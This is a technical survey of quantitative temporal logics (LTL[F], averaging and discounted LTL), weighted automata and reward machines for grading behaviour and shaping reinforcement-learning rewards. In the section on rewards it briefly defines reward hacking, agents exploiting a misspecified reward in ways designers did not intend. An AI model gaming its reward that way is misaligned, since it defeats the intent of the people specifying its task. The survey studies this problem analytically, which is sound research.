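# Quantitative temporal logics and weighted automata: specifications that grade behaviour

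## Verdicts, rewards and the space between them

Quantitative temporal logics and weighted automata are formal languages for grading a system's behaviour over time. They grew out of formal verification, which uses mathematics to check whether a program or circuit meets its specification. In classical verification, "the property is either true or false of the system" (Henzinger, 2010, *From boolean to quantitative notions of correctness*). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, but the numbers usually carry no record of the requirements behind them.

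Quantitative languages lie between verdicts and rewards. In a quantitative temporal logic, a formula gives each behaviour a grade, usually between 0 and 1. A weighted automaton is a finite automaton with numbers on its transitions, which it uses to compute a value for each behaviour. The open question is how far these languages can combine the structure of a logical specification with the ability of rewards to express tradeoffs.

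### Traces and linear temporal logic

An atomic proposition, or proposition for short, is a statement, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine", that is either true or false at each step. The label of a step is the set of propositions that hold at that step, and the trace of a behaviour is its sequence of labels, called a word in automata theory. Traces may be infinite, which suits servers, controllers and other systems that should run without end.

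Linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for the verification of programs, builds requirements on traces from propositions, the ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), and four temporal operators. With φ and ψ standing for any formulas, and positions counted from 0:

- X φ ("next") is true at position i if φ is true at position i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at position i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.
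- F φ ("eventually") is true at position i if φ is true at i or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") is true at position i if φ is true at i and at every later position.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The list is partly redundant, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

Most useful requirements nest these operators. G (request → F grant) requires a grant at or after every request. G F p is true when p holds infinitely often, and F G p when p holds at every step from some point on. LTL also has a version for finite traces, LTLf, which suits tasks that end but loses some distinctions. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that on finite traces, G F p and F G p both mean that p holds at the last step.

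### Automata

Algorithms usually start by converting a formula into a finite automaton. An automaton has finitely many states, one of them initial, and a rule that gives the states it may move to from each state on each label. A run is a sequence of moves it can make while reading a trace. In a deterministic automaton, each state and label allow exactly one move, so each trace has exactly one run. A nondeterministic automaton may have several runs on the same trace, and it accepts the trace if at least one of them is accepting.

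A run on a finite trace is accepting if it ends in a state designated as accepting. For every LTLf formula, there is a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) relies on this equivalence. An infinite trace has no last state, so the standard automaton for infinite traces, the Büchi automaton, accepts a trace if some run on it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

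Nondeterminism is harmless when an automaton only defines a set of traces, but awkward when the automaton is used to control a system. For example, a two-state Büchi automaton for F G p can wait in its first state for any number of steps and then move to a second state, where it may remain only while p holds. If the trace satisfies F G p, some run makes the move at the right moment. But the right moment depends on the rest of the trace, which a controller does not have when it must act. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, note that for this reason a calculation with an arbitrary nondeterministic automaton can give the wrong value for the best achievable probability of success. They restrict themselves to automata whose choices never cause such an error.

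### Decision processes, rewards and reward machines

The standard model of an agent acting under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. A labelling function lists the propositions true in each state, so every run yields a trace. A policy picks an action, possibly at random, given the history so far. Fixing a policy gives a probability distribution over traces.

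A reward function attaches a number to each transition. Comparing policies then requires some way to turn an endless sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … into a single number, and two ways dominate:

- The discounted sum is r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor λ lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- The mean payoff is the value that the average (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n approaches as n grows. If the averages never settle, the usual convention takes their limit inferior, the lowest level to which they keep returning.

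With a reward of 1 at every step and λ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 100, and the first hundred steps contribute about 63 of it. The mean payoff of the same sequence is 1, and it stays at 1 if zeros replace the first million rewards. Kazemi and colleagues argue that averaging fits tasks without a natural end, because discounting favours short-term gains and pushing λ towards 1 makes learning slow and unstable. But learning algorithms for averaging typically have guarantees only if the agent can reach every state from every other.

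An ordinary reward function is Markovian, meaning that the reward depends only on the current transition. Many tasks, however, depend on what happened earlier. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) handles these with a finite automaton that reads the labels of a behaviour and, in its simple form, emits a number at each step. In the running example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine stays in its initial state until the robot reaches the coffee, then moves to a second state. If the robot reaches the office from there, the episode ends with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the episode with a reward of 0. The reward for entering the office is therefore 1 if the robot has already fetched the coffee and 0 if it has not.

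In LTL, the same task is ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office)). The formula specifies what should happen, while the reward machine specifies how to reward it, a difference that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes as declarative versus procedural. For finite traces, *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a mechanical translation from formula to machine, which converts the formula into a deterministic automaton and then emits 1 in accepting states and 0 in all others. A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward, but because reward machines have finite memory, none can base rewards on an unbounded count, such as the number of visits to a state.

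### Three failures with one verdict

Let "good" be a proposition that holds at every step where a system works as it should, and let the requirement be G good, which means that every step is good. Consider three infinite traces.

- The rare-fault trace is bad at positions 99, 199, 299 and so on, and good everywhere else.
- The bad-start trace is bad at positions 0 to 9 and good ever after.
- The late-collapse trace is good at positions 0 to 999 and bad ever after.

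The formula G good is false on all three traces, and also on a trace with no good steps. In *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, Tabuada and Neider (2015) observe that such a formula can be true in only one way but false in many, and that LTL does not distinguish among the ways it can be false.

A true-or-false verdict also treats all successes as equal. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2016), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, consider the requirement that a grant or a denial eventually follows every request. It is true whether the answers come at once or after long waits, and also when no one ever makes a request. Radhakrishna (2014), in *Quantitative Specifications for Verification and Synthesis*, objects both that acceptable systems are not all equally good and that "not all unacceptable systems are equally bad".

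How the three traces should rank depends on what the system is for. If the owner of a device scraps it after 500 steps, the late-collapse trace shows no faults, the rare-fault trace shows five and the bad-start trace shows ten. If the device runs forever, the ranking reverses. The bad-start trace then has ten faults in total, the rare-fault trace has one every hundred steps, and the late-collapse trace has a fault at every step after step 999. Any language that grades these traces builds in a choice about how to rank them, even if the specifier doesn't notice it.

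A defender of plain LTL can point out that other formulas do separate the traces. F G good is true of the bad-start trace alone, and G F good is true of the bad-start and rare-fault traces. But no single formula expresses the judgement that one of these failures is milder than another, so the specifier has to remember it or record it in a separate list of priorities.

The other reply is that LTL does yield numbers in a Markov decision process, since one can score a policy by the probability that its trace satisfies the formula. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines LTL objectives this way. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten then scores higher than one that succeeds six times in ten. But the score measures only how often a policy succeeds, so three policies that are certain to produce the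 three traces above all score 0, and an agent learning from that score can't tell which of them to improve on. Adalat and Belardinelli give this as the reason Boolean specifications lead to sparse rewards, where feedback often arrives only once the agent has satisfied the whole formula.

### Where a number came from

Any reward function, together with a way of adding up rewards, ranks all policies, ties included, so every pair can be compared. But not every ranking comes from a reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks and environments, no Markovian reward captures the task. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) gives the example of lexicographic preference, which a single number cannot represent. Under such a preference, no gain on the second objective makes up for any loss on the first.

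Comparisons between rewards and logic also depend on how one measures expressiveness. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* treats reward machines as less expressive than LTL because reward machines amount to regular expressions and cannot state requirements on infinite sequences. Subramani and colleagues compare the policy rankings each formalism can produce. By that measure, reward machines, LTL and mean payoff can each express a task that the other two cannot.

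The more basic difficulty with a reward is that the total does not show which requirement produced it. Suppose the office robot earns 10 for delivering coffee, earns 5 for delivering mail and loses 5 for each broken decoration. A total of 5 may mean that it delivered the mail and broke nothing, or that it delivered coffee and broke a decoration. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that Q-values, the learned estimates of future reward on which many agents act, have the same problem. Its remedy is to keep a separate estimate for each component of the reward. This helps an observer, provided that the designer wrote the reward as a sum of meaningful parts, but the agent still maximises the sum.

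Radhakrishna remarks that adding a requirement to a logical specification takes one more conjunct. Adding a term to a reward function means choosing its size relative to every existing term, and a bad choice can produce what Alur and colleagues, following common usage, call reward hacking, meaning behaviour that the designer did not want but that the misspecified reward favours. But those sizes also let a reward express a tradeoff. With the numbers above, one delivery of coffee is worth two broken decorations, and a designer who thinks this too lenient can change a single number. Radhakrishna argues that changing the tradeoff in a Boolean framework means rewriting the specification from scratch.

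### The simplest graded connectives

One way to get numbers out of a formula without giving up its structure starts from a different notation for ordinary LTL. Tabuada and Neider write 1 for true and 0 for false and define the logic by arithmetic. If φ has value x and ψ has value y, then

- ¬φ has value 1 − x,
- φ ∧ ψ has value min(x, y),
- φ ∨ ψ has value max(x, y).

The temporal operators follow the same pattern. G φ takes the minimum of the values of φ over all positions from the current one on, and F φ takes the maximum. (On infinite traces, these are an infimum and a supremum.) For each such position j, φ U ψ takes the minimum of the value of ψ at j and the values of φ at all such positions before j, and then takes the maximum over j. When the inputs are 0 and 1, these definitions reproduce the Boolean semantics. They also accept any values in between, and the output is then a grade,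 the satisfaction value of the formula on the trace.

If one requirement has value 0.9 and another 0.4, their conjunction has value 0.4 and their disjunction 0.9. Some laws of Boolean logic still hold, such as the equivalence of ¬(φ ∧ ψ) and ¬φ ∨ ¬ψ, but others don't. For example, p ∨ ¬p is always true in Boolean logic, but here it has value 0.5 when p does.

Reading conjunction as a minimum makes a grade easier to trace than a sum does. The value of a conjunction is always the value of one of its conjuncts, so a low grade can be traced to the requirement responsible and, through G, to the worst step. The same property makes the grade coarse. Raising the 0.9 above to 1 changes nothing, because a high grade on one requirement cannot compensate for a low grade on another. And if "good" itself could take intermediate values, G good would be 0.2 both on a trace with one step at 0.2 and perfect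 steps otherwise, and on a trace that stays at 0.2 throughout.

The new connectives make no difference for the three traces. "Good" is either 0 or 1 at every step, and each trace contains a 0, so the minimum is 0 each time. Almagor and colleagues state that with Boolean propositions and only these three functions, every formula has value 0 or 1 and the logic is LTL again. To get values between 0 and 1, Adalat and Belardinelli use a labelling function that assigns each proposition a number from that range in each state. Almagor and colleagues can keep the propositions Boolean and add further functions to the logic, including a weighted average.

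## LTL with quality operators and averages

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2013) introduced LTL[F] in *Formalizing and reasoning about quality*. It extends LTL with a chosen set F of functions for combining grades, each of which takes one or more numbers between 0 and 1 and returns another. This F is unrelated to the temporal operator F ("eventually"). Propositions in LTL[F] are Boolean, so every intermediate grade comes from a function that the specifier put into the formula.

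True has value 1, False has value 0, and a proposition has value 1 at the steps where it holds and 0 elsewhere. X φ has the value that φ has at the next step, and U, F and G take the same minima and maxima over positions as before. The one new rule is that f(φ₁, …, φₖ), for any function f in the set, has the value that f returns on the values of φ₁, …, φₖ. Negation, conjunction and disjunction are the special cases 1 − x, minimum and maximum. Almagor and colleagues add several further functions, of which two matter most:

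- ◇λ φ multiplies the value of φ by a constant λ between 0 and 1. (Some texts write "eventually" as ◇. This ◇ always carries a number and only scales a value.)
- φ ⊕λ ψ is the weighted average λx + (1 − λ)y, where x is the value of φ and y the value of ψ.

For example, grant ⊕¾ X grant has value 1 if a grant holds at this step and the next, ¾ if it holds only at this step, and ¼ if it holds only at the next. A minimum would give 0 in the last two cases. The average lets a grant at one step partly compensate for a missing grant at the other, and the specifier decides how much by choosing the weight.

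### A request formula on three traces

Consider the formula G (req → (X grant ∨ ◇½ F grant)). An implication from a formula with value x to one with value y has value max(1 − x, y), so every step without a request scores 1. A step with a request scores 1 if a grant holds at the next step, ½ if a grant holds only at the same step or after the next one, and 0 if no grant holds from the request onwards. G takes the lowest score on the trace. Suppose requests arrive only at positions 0 and 10.

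| Trace | Grants at | Score at 0 | Score at 10 | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 1 and 14 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Missing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This is the ranking the specifier presumably wanted, but small changes to the traces disrupt it. If a third request arrives at position 20 and gets its grant at 21, the value of the trace with the missing grant rises from 0 to ½, because any later grant satisfies F grant for the request at position 10. The LTL formula G (req → F grant) has the same weakness and is true of that trace. A grant at the same step as its request scores only ½ unless it lasts until the next step, because X checks only the next step. The value also stays at ½ whether the late grant comes at position 14 or 14,000, and whether one grant is late or all are.

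A specifier can distinguish a few more delays by adding terms such as ◇¾ X X grant. Almagor and colleagues point out that this only divides the future into finitely many near zones and one far zone. Discounting operators are needed for grades that keep falling as the delay grows.

The formula has value 1 on a trace with no requests. The quality functions do help here. Almagor and colleagues suggest G ((◇⅓ ¬req) ∨ F grant), which has value ⅓ on a trace with neither requests nor grants, so a system that satisfies the specification only because it receives no requests no longer gets value 1.

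Another of their examples shows how easy it is to choose the wrong constant. A vending machine must always have coffee or tea, and having both is "nice to have". To limit how far a lack of one drink can lower the grade, they apply the function λx + (1 − λ) to the value x of the requirement that both are available, with λ = ¾. If the machine ever runs out of one drink, the value of the whole formula drops to ¼. That is a heavy penalty for missing something merely nice to have, and with λ = ¼ the value would have been ¾.

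### Why a formula has only finitely many values

Each LTL[F] formula has finitely many possible values, even though there are infinitely many traces and a trace can be infinitely long. The proof works upwards from the smallest subformulas. A proposition has two values, and X φ has the same possible values as φ. The value of φ U ψ is always a value of φ or a value of ψ, because minimum and maximum each return one of their inputs. Only a function f applied to subformulas can therefore produce new values, and it produces at most one for each combination of inputs. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of values of the subformulas, so a formula with n symbols has at most 2ⁿ values.

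The request formula has nine symbols, so the bound is 512 values, but it takes only three. Some formulas come close to the bound. In p₁ ⊕½ (p₂ ⊕½ (p₃ ⊕½ …)), the propositions have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the formula's value is the label read as a binary fraction. With n propositions, the formula can take at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ values.

Because each formula has only finitely many possible values, Almagor and colleagues can also construct, for every formula φ and every set P of values, an ordinary LTL formula that is true exactly when the value of φ lies in P. The request formula has value 1 exactly when G (req → X grant) is true, and value at least ½ exactly when G (req → F grant) is true. It thus combines a requirement and its fallback in one formula, and grades meeting only the fallback as half as good. LTL can describe every set of traces defined by a threshold on an LTL[F] formula, but it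 lacks this ranking and may need a far longer formula.

### An automaton for "the value lies in P"

Because the translation into LTL can cause an exponential increase in length, Almagor and colleagues build an automaton directly. The classical construction for LTL, by Vardi and Wolper, uses states that record which subformulas are true at the current step. In the new construction, each state records a value for every subformula. The automaton is nondeterministic. It guesses the values, and the following conditions rule out wrong guesses:

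- In the initial state, the value of the whole formula lies in P.
- Within each state, the values agree with the functions. If ψ has value ½, for instance, then ◇½ ψ has value ¼.
- The propositions with value 1 are exactly those in the label that the automaton reads.
- The value of X ψ in one state equals the value of ψ in the next.
- The value of φ U ψ equals the larger of two numbers: the value of ψ now, and the minimum of the value of φ now and the value of φ U ψ in the next state.

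These conditions alone would let the automaton give F grant the value 1 at every step of a trace without grants, since each value is consistent with the value at the next step. The acceptance condition rules this out by requiring, for each subformula φ U ψ, that the run infinitely often visit a state where φ U ψ and ψ have equal values. F grant abbreviates "true U grant", and grant has value 0 throughout the trace, so a run that always gives F grant the value 1 never meets the condition. For finite traces, the automaton uses the same states and transitions but tests for equality at the last step.

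If a formula has n subformulas, each with at most 2ⁿ possible values, the automaton has at most 2^(n²) states, compared with at most 2ⁿ for the LTL construction.

Model checking measures how well a system satisfies a formula, using the value of the system's worst trace. To decide whether this value is at least t, an algorithm builds the automaton for "the value is below t" and searches for a counterexample, which is a trace of the system that the automaton accepts. Because the algorithm can generate states as needed, it uses memory only polynomial in the length of the formula. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, as is LTL model checking. To find the exact value, the algorithm repeats the test for each possible value, reusing the same memory.

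Synthesis is the problem of constructing a controller that guarantees the highest possible value whatever inputs its environment sends. This takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, again as for LTL. Both results assume that the functions are not too hard to compute.

LTL and LTL[F] share a complexity class, but that describes only worst-case growth, and their bounds can still differ greatly. For ten subformulas, the bounds above are about a thousand states for LTL and 2¹⁰⁰ for LTL[F]. However, Almagor and colleagues note that on a formula without quality functions, their automaton is almost identical to the classical one. The extra states thus come from the values that the formula can actually take, so a formula with a few fixed grades needs extra states for only a few values.

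The same method can compare two specifications. The formula φ ⊕½ ¬ψ has value ½ + ½(x − y) when φ has value x and ψ has value y, so its highest possible value determines the most by which φ can exceed ψ on any trace. The method also handles systems in which propositions take values between 0 and 1 in each state, since a finite system contains only finitely many such values. Almagor and colleagues left open how to synthesise the best system when the propositions can take any value in that range.

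### Averaging over time

The operator ⊕ averages the values of several formulas at one moment. Even this makes model checking undecidable if the logic also has discounting operators. Averaging over time extends the logic further. On the rare-fault trace, which is bad at every hundredth step, the long-run average of "good" is 0.99, and with a fault at every nth step it is 1 − 1/n. A single averaging operator therefore yields infinitely many values, so no LTL[F] formula can reproduce it.

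*Averaging in LTL* (Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel, 2014) adds two averaging operators. The long-run average of φ is the mean payoff of its values. The average-until of φ and ψ is defined like φ U ψ, but uses the average of φ over the steps before position j instead of the minimum.

Suppose "load" is the fraction of a workshop's machines in use, and it is 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 over four steps, after which the jobs are finished and "stop" holds once. The ordinary formula load U stop has value 0.2, the minimum load over those steps. The average-until has value 0.8, the mean load, which also reflects the three steps at full load.

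Bouyer and colleagues prove that, for LTL with averaging operators, no algorithm can decide for every system and formula whether some run has a value of at least ½. The same holds for the other comparisons with ½, for the best value that the system's runs approach, and for approximate versions of these questions. The proof encodes the halting problem for two-counter machines and works even when all propositions are Boolean.

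With averages over time, a best run may not exist, a difficulty that LTL[F] avoids. In one of their examples, a system can produce one step labelled a, one labelled b, then k labelled c for any k, and then alternate between b and c. The average-until of c and b has value k/(k + 2) when k is at least 3. The values approach 1 as k grows, but no run reaches 1, and the run that stays at c forever has value 0 because b never returns.

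Satisfiability can be undecidable even when formulas are only true or false. In *Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic*, Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2012) let a formula require that deadlines be met in at least 95% of cases. They found that no algorithm can decide whether such formulas are satisfiable, though a fragment more expressive than LTL remains decidable. Bouyer and colleagues found a flaw in the original undecidability proof and report that the proof can be repaired.

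The position of the average in the formula matters more. *Temporal specifications with accumulative values* (Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) adds numerical assertions to logics that otherwise remain Boolean, and distinguishes averages over a whole infinite run from running totals.

Model checking remains decidable when LTL is extended with assertions about long-run averages, such as that the average income over a run is at least 5. Removing a finite prefix of a run doesn't change its long-run average, so such an assertion is true at every position or at none, and it can be moved outside the temporal operators. Two assertions have four combinations of truth values. For each combination, the algorithm looks for a run that satisfies an ordinary LTL formula and whose averages meet or miss the thresholds as the truth values require.

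Running assertions concern the sum or average from the start up to the current step. They can be true at one step and false at the next, so the argument fails, and LTL with running sums or running averages is undecidable. Boker and colleagues found a decidable logic with such assertions, which can express what a system can reach but not that some run satisfies a condition at every step. It can express the requirement that at every reachable point, at least 95% of the outputs so far have been correct and the energy level has never been negative. A single reachable point is enough to violate this requirement, and the sums at that point depend only on how often the path to it used each transition. Checking the requirement therefore reduces to a question about whole numbers and addition, for which a decision procedure has existed since 1929. The procedure is slow, with a running time bounded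 by a triple exponential.

That logic can also restrict the average waiting time, which is the total number of steps spent waiting divided by the number of requests. On the late trace in the table above, the waits are 1 and 4 steps, so the average after the second grant is 2.5. This is closer to what most people mean by prompt service than the grade of ½, and every delay affects it. But the specification can only compare the average with a constant, since comparing two averages makes the problem undecidable again. The result is also always true or false, so an average that just misses its threshold fails in the same way as one that misses it by far.

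### Reward monitors from graded formulas

Adalat and Belardinelli use graded formulas to train agents that learn from experience, without the system model that model checking needs. Their logic, which they call LTLf[F], is a finite-trace version of LTL[F] whose only functions are minimum, maximum and 1 − x. It has no ◇½ and no ⊕, so it cannot express the request formula above. The grades come from the propositions. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the value of "balanced" falls from 1 to 0 as the pole tilts from upright to 0.209 radians.

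Their construction turns a formula into a register machine, which is a finite-state machine that also stores numbers. It recursively gives each subformula a register. A proposition's register holds its current grade, the register for ¬φ holds 1 minus the value of φ, and the register for φ ∧ ψ holds the smaller of the values of φ and ψ. The register for G φ holds the lowest value of φ so far, and the register for F φ holds the highest. At each step the agent receives the value of the whole formula's register, multiplied by a weight. The rewards are therefore dense, whereas a Boolean monitor gives rewards only in accepting states. The number of machine states grows linearly with formula length.

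A specification usually contains several formulas, each with its own weight, and the total reward is their weighted sum. Taking the minimum within a formula prevents a high grade on one part from offsetting a low grade on another. The weighted sum allows this between formulas, so the designer has to choose the weights. Safety formulas are an exception because once the agent violates one, the machine gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode, regardless of the other formulas' values.

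The construction has two weaknesses. The learner's state combines the states of the environment and the machine but omits the registers, which the rewards depend on. An agent that has already reached the goal can therefore be in the same state as one that has not, even though they receive different rewards under F goal. This undermines the theorem that a policy based on the combined state alone is enough.

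The update rules, taken literally, also get the order of nested events wrong. The formula F (coffee ∧ F office) requires a robot to fetch coffee and then go to the office. But the register for F office holds the highest value of "office" so far, so it records past visits to the office rather than future ones. If the robot is at the coffee machine only at step 1 and in the office only at step 2, the registers give 0. In the opposite order they give 1. Most formulas in the experiments do not nest operators in this way.

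Adalat and Belardinelli compared handwritten rewards (usually those supplied with the environment) to rewards from Boolean and graded monitors in 12 standard environments. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning in the six grid worlds, with 500 runs each, and by a policy-gradient method in the other six, with 10 runs each. An evaluator scored task completion at the end of each episode, and the agent never received this score. The results are averages over all of training, so they reflect the speed of learning as well as the final policy.

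| Environment | Handwritten reward (%) | Boolean monitor (%) | Graded monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
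| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The table supports a weaker claim than the abstract, which says that graded monitors "consistently subsume" Boolean ones and outperform them in some environments. The graded monitor scores higher in 11 environments, but by less than 2.5 percentage points in six of them. In Frozen Lake, the Boolean monitor scores about three points higher, well outside the confidence intervals. The handwritten reward scores highest of the three in nine environments. The abstract also reports faster convergence, but in the six environments where both monitors converged, the graded one needed fewer episodes in three and more in the other three.

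The largest gap, 90 points in Acrobot, is hard to interpret. The task is to swing a two-link pendulum up to a target height. The Boolean specification rewards reaching the height with weight 10, while the graded one uses weight 50 and also rewards upward speed. The gap therefore combines the effects of grading, the larger weight and the additional reward. In Frozen Lake, both monitors use the same Boolean propositions, so graded propositions did not cause the difference there.

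The comparisons in Cartpole, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker are fairer because both monitors use the same formulas and weights. The graded monitor leads by 2, 27 and 7 points, respectively. But the Boolean "upright" in Pendulum requires the pendulum to be exactly vertical, which almost never happens in a continuous simulation. A more lenient definition might have closed much of the gap. The task completion measure also favours the graded monitor in all three environments, because it is an average of the same graded quantities that this monitor rewards.

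Adalat and Belardinelli attribute the gap between the monitors entirely to how well a designer can define graded propositions for an environment. The designer has to decide what each grade measures, because the formula specifies only how the grades combine. In small grids with obstacles, a grade based on distance can draw the agent towards dead ends, and Adalat and Belardinelli often found Boolean propositions simpler to use.

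## Discounted LTL

A response after two steps is usually better than one after two hundred, and a fault today usually matters more than one next year. Discounted temporal logics lower the grade a little with every step, whereas LTL[F] can distinguish only finitely many delays.

Discounting came to verification from economics. In *Discounting the future in systems theory* (2003), De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar argued that for a system that never terminates, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. Discounting also made their theory robust, since a small change to a system could cause only a small change in its values. In *Model checking discounted temporal properties* (2005), De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues then discounted CTL, a logic about the branching tree of a system's possible futures. They found that two standard ways of defining CTL, which agree when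 formulas are true or false, give different values when discounted.

### Discounted until, eventually and always

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, added discounted operators to LTL. A discounting function η assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each delay 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weights must fall at every step and tend to 0, as λⁱ and 1/(i + 1) do. With delays counted from the current position, the operators work as follows:

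- For φ Uη ψ, take each delay j in turn and find the smallest of these numbers: η(j) times the value of ψ at j, and η(i) times the value of φ at each earlier delay i. The value of the formula is the highest result over all j.
- Fη φ has the highest value that η(j) times the value of φ at j reaches.
- Gη φ abbreviates ¬Fη ¬φ. Its value is the lowest that 1 − η(j)(1 − x) reaches, where x is the value of φ at j.

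If a proposition p first holds at position n, Fη p has value η(n). If p first fails at position n, Gη p has value 1 − η(n), and if p never fails, the value is 1.

The ordinary operators remain available, so G (req → Fη grant) counts every request equally but reduces the value of each grant with delay. With η(i) = 0.99ⁱ, a request at position 10 scores 0.96 if the grant comes at 14 and almost 0 if it comes at 14,000. The LTL[F] formula in the previous section gave both ½. As in LTL[F], a grant for a later request also counts for an earlier one that was ignored. If the request at 10 is ignored and a later request is granted at 21, the ignored request still scores 0.90.

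Alur and colleagues use a stricter version without undiscounted temporal operators. Every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1 and uses the weights λⁱ. The value of Xλ φ is λ times the value of φ at the next step.

In both versions, the discounted until can have a lower value when φ dips later, which specifiers may not expect. Suppose that ψ holds only at position 60, that φ has value 1 except for one step at 0.5, and that λ = 0.99. Then φ Uλ ψ has value 0.5 if the dip is at position 0 but 0.30 if it is at position 50, because the weight shrinks the value of φ rather than its shortfall from 1. Gλ φ does the opposite, rising from 0.5 to 0.70 when the dip moves from position 0 to 50.

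### Only the first fault counts

The table gives the grades of the three traces from the start of the report, with λ = 0.99. For comparison, the last column gives the discounted sum with a reward of 0.01 for each good step, so that a trace without faults also has value 1.

| Trace | First fault at | Gλ good | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late collapse | 1000 | 0.99996 | 0.99996 |
| Rare faults | 99 | 0.63 | 0.994 |
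| Bad start | 0 | 0 | 0.904 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the discounted sum depends on every fault, while Gλ good depends only on when the first occurs. A trace with a single fault at position 0 has a Gλ good value of 0 and a discounted sum of 0.99. If the rare-fault trace were bad at every step from position 99 onwards, Gλ good would still be 0.63, but the sum would drop from 0.994 to 0.63. In general, Gλ good equals the discounted sum a trace would have if its first fault were permanent.

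Changing λ changes the grades that Gλ good gives to traces but never their order, whereas it can change their order by discounted sum. So no choice of λ makes Gλ good rank the trace with the bad start higher, even for a device that recovers after ten steps and will run forever.

The value of Fλ Gλ good comes from the best unbroken stretch of good steps, which scores higher the earlier it begins and the longer it lasts. This raises the bad start to 0.90 and leaves the rare faults at 0.63, but the late collapse still scores highest, at 0.99996, although only the bad start satisfies plain F G good. The strict version therefore cannot require that something hold forever from some point on, while Almagor and colleagues' version still can because it keeps plain F and G.

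### A contradiction that tells the agent what to do

The LTL formula G p ∧ F ¬p requires p to hold always and to fail at some point. No trace satisfies it, so a satisfiability check would reveal the mistake. Alur and colleagues use its discounted version, Gλ p ∧ Fλ ¬p, to show how competing requirements shape a policy. If p first fails at position k, the formula has value min(1 − λᵏ, λᵏ). Holding p for longer raises the grade for "always" and lowers the grade for "eventually not".

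| p first fails at | Value with λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 69 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.13 |
| never | 0 |

The best policy is therefore to hold p for 69 steps and then drop it. With λ = 0.9 the best holding time is 7 steps, and with λ = 0.999 it is 693.

Whoever wrote this formula very likely did not intend this result. A designer might want a machine to run for a while and then stop for maintenance, but would presumably choose the length of the run directly. Here the length follows from a discount factor that the designer may have picked to express impatience. More likely, two people contributed incompatible requirements, and combining them gave the agent a precise instruction that neither person intended.

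A threshold offers some protection against contradictory specifications. The values of φ and ¬φ add up to 1, so φ ∧ ¬φ cannot exceed 0.5, and no policy can meet a threshold of 0.6. But a low best value does not prove a contradiction, because Fλ goal also stays below 0.5 if the goal is at least 69 steps away.

Formulas that look sensible can also lead to compromises of this kind. Almagor and colleagues describe a disk with an error-correcting procedure that adds errors at first and fixes more the longer it runs. They grade the disk by G Fη (init ∧ ¬Fμ terminate), which is meant to favour short waits between starts and long runs. But a long run delays the next start. If the discount functions η and μ are both 0.99ⁱ and the procedure restarts one step after it ends, the best regular schedule uses runs of 69 steps and scores only 0.25.

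The formula also doesn't capture a danger that Almagor and colleagues mention, that even one very short run causes many errors. Inserting a one-step run into that schedule lowers the value only to 0.245, because Fη can take its value from the next start after the bad run. The same insertion would lower the value of G (init → ¬Fμ terminate) to 0.01.

### Why thresholds keep model checking decidable

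Model checking for LTL[F] relied on each formula having finitely many values, but even the simple formula Fη p has infinitely many. Almagor and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a threshold t and asking whether a system's worst value is at least t. The threshold turns a discounted delay into a deadline. For example, with η(i) = 0.99ⁱ, Fη grant exceeds 0.5 exactly when a grant comes within 68 steps, which a finite automaton can check by counting steps.

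The states of the automaton are assertions, such as "φ Uη ψ has a value above t". On reading a label, the automaton can either check that ψ has a high enough value now, or check that φ does and carry the assertion to the next step with η shifted by one. Each shift lowers the function's starting weight. Once that weight is no higher than t, the assertion must be false, and the automaton needs no further states for it. Similarly, assertions that a value is below t eventually become true. Every discounting function tends to 0, so for any t above 0 both happen after finitely many steps.

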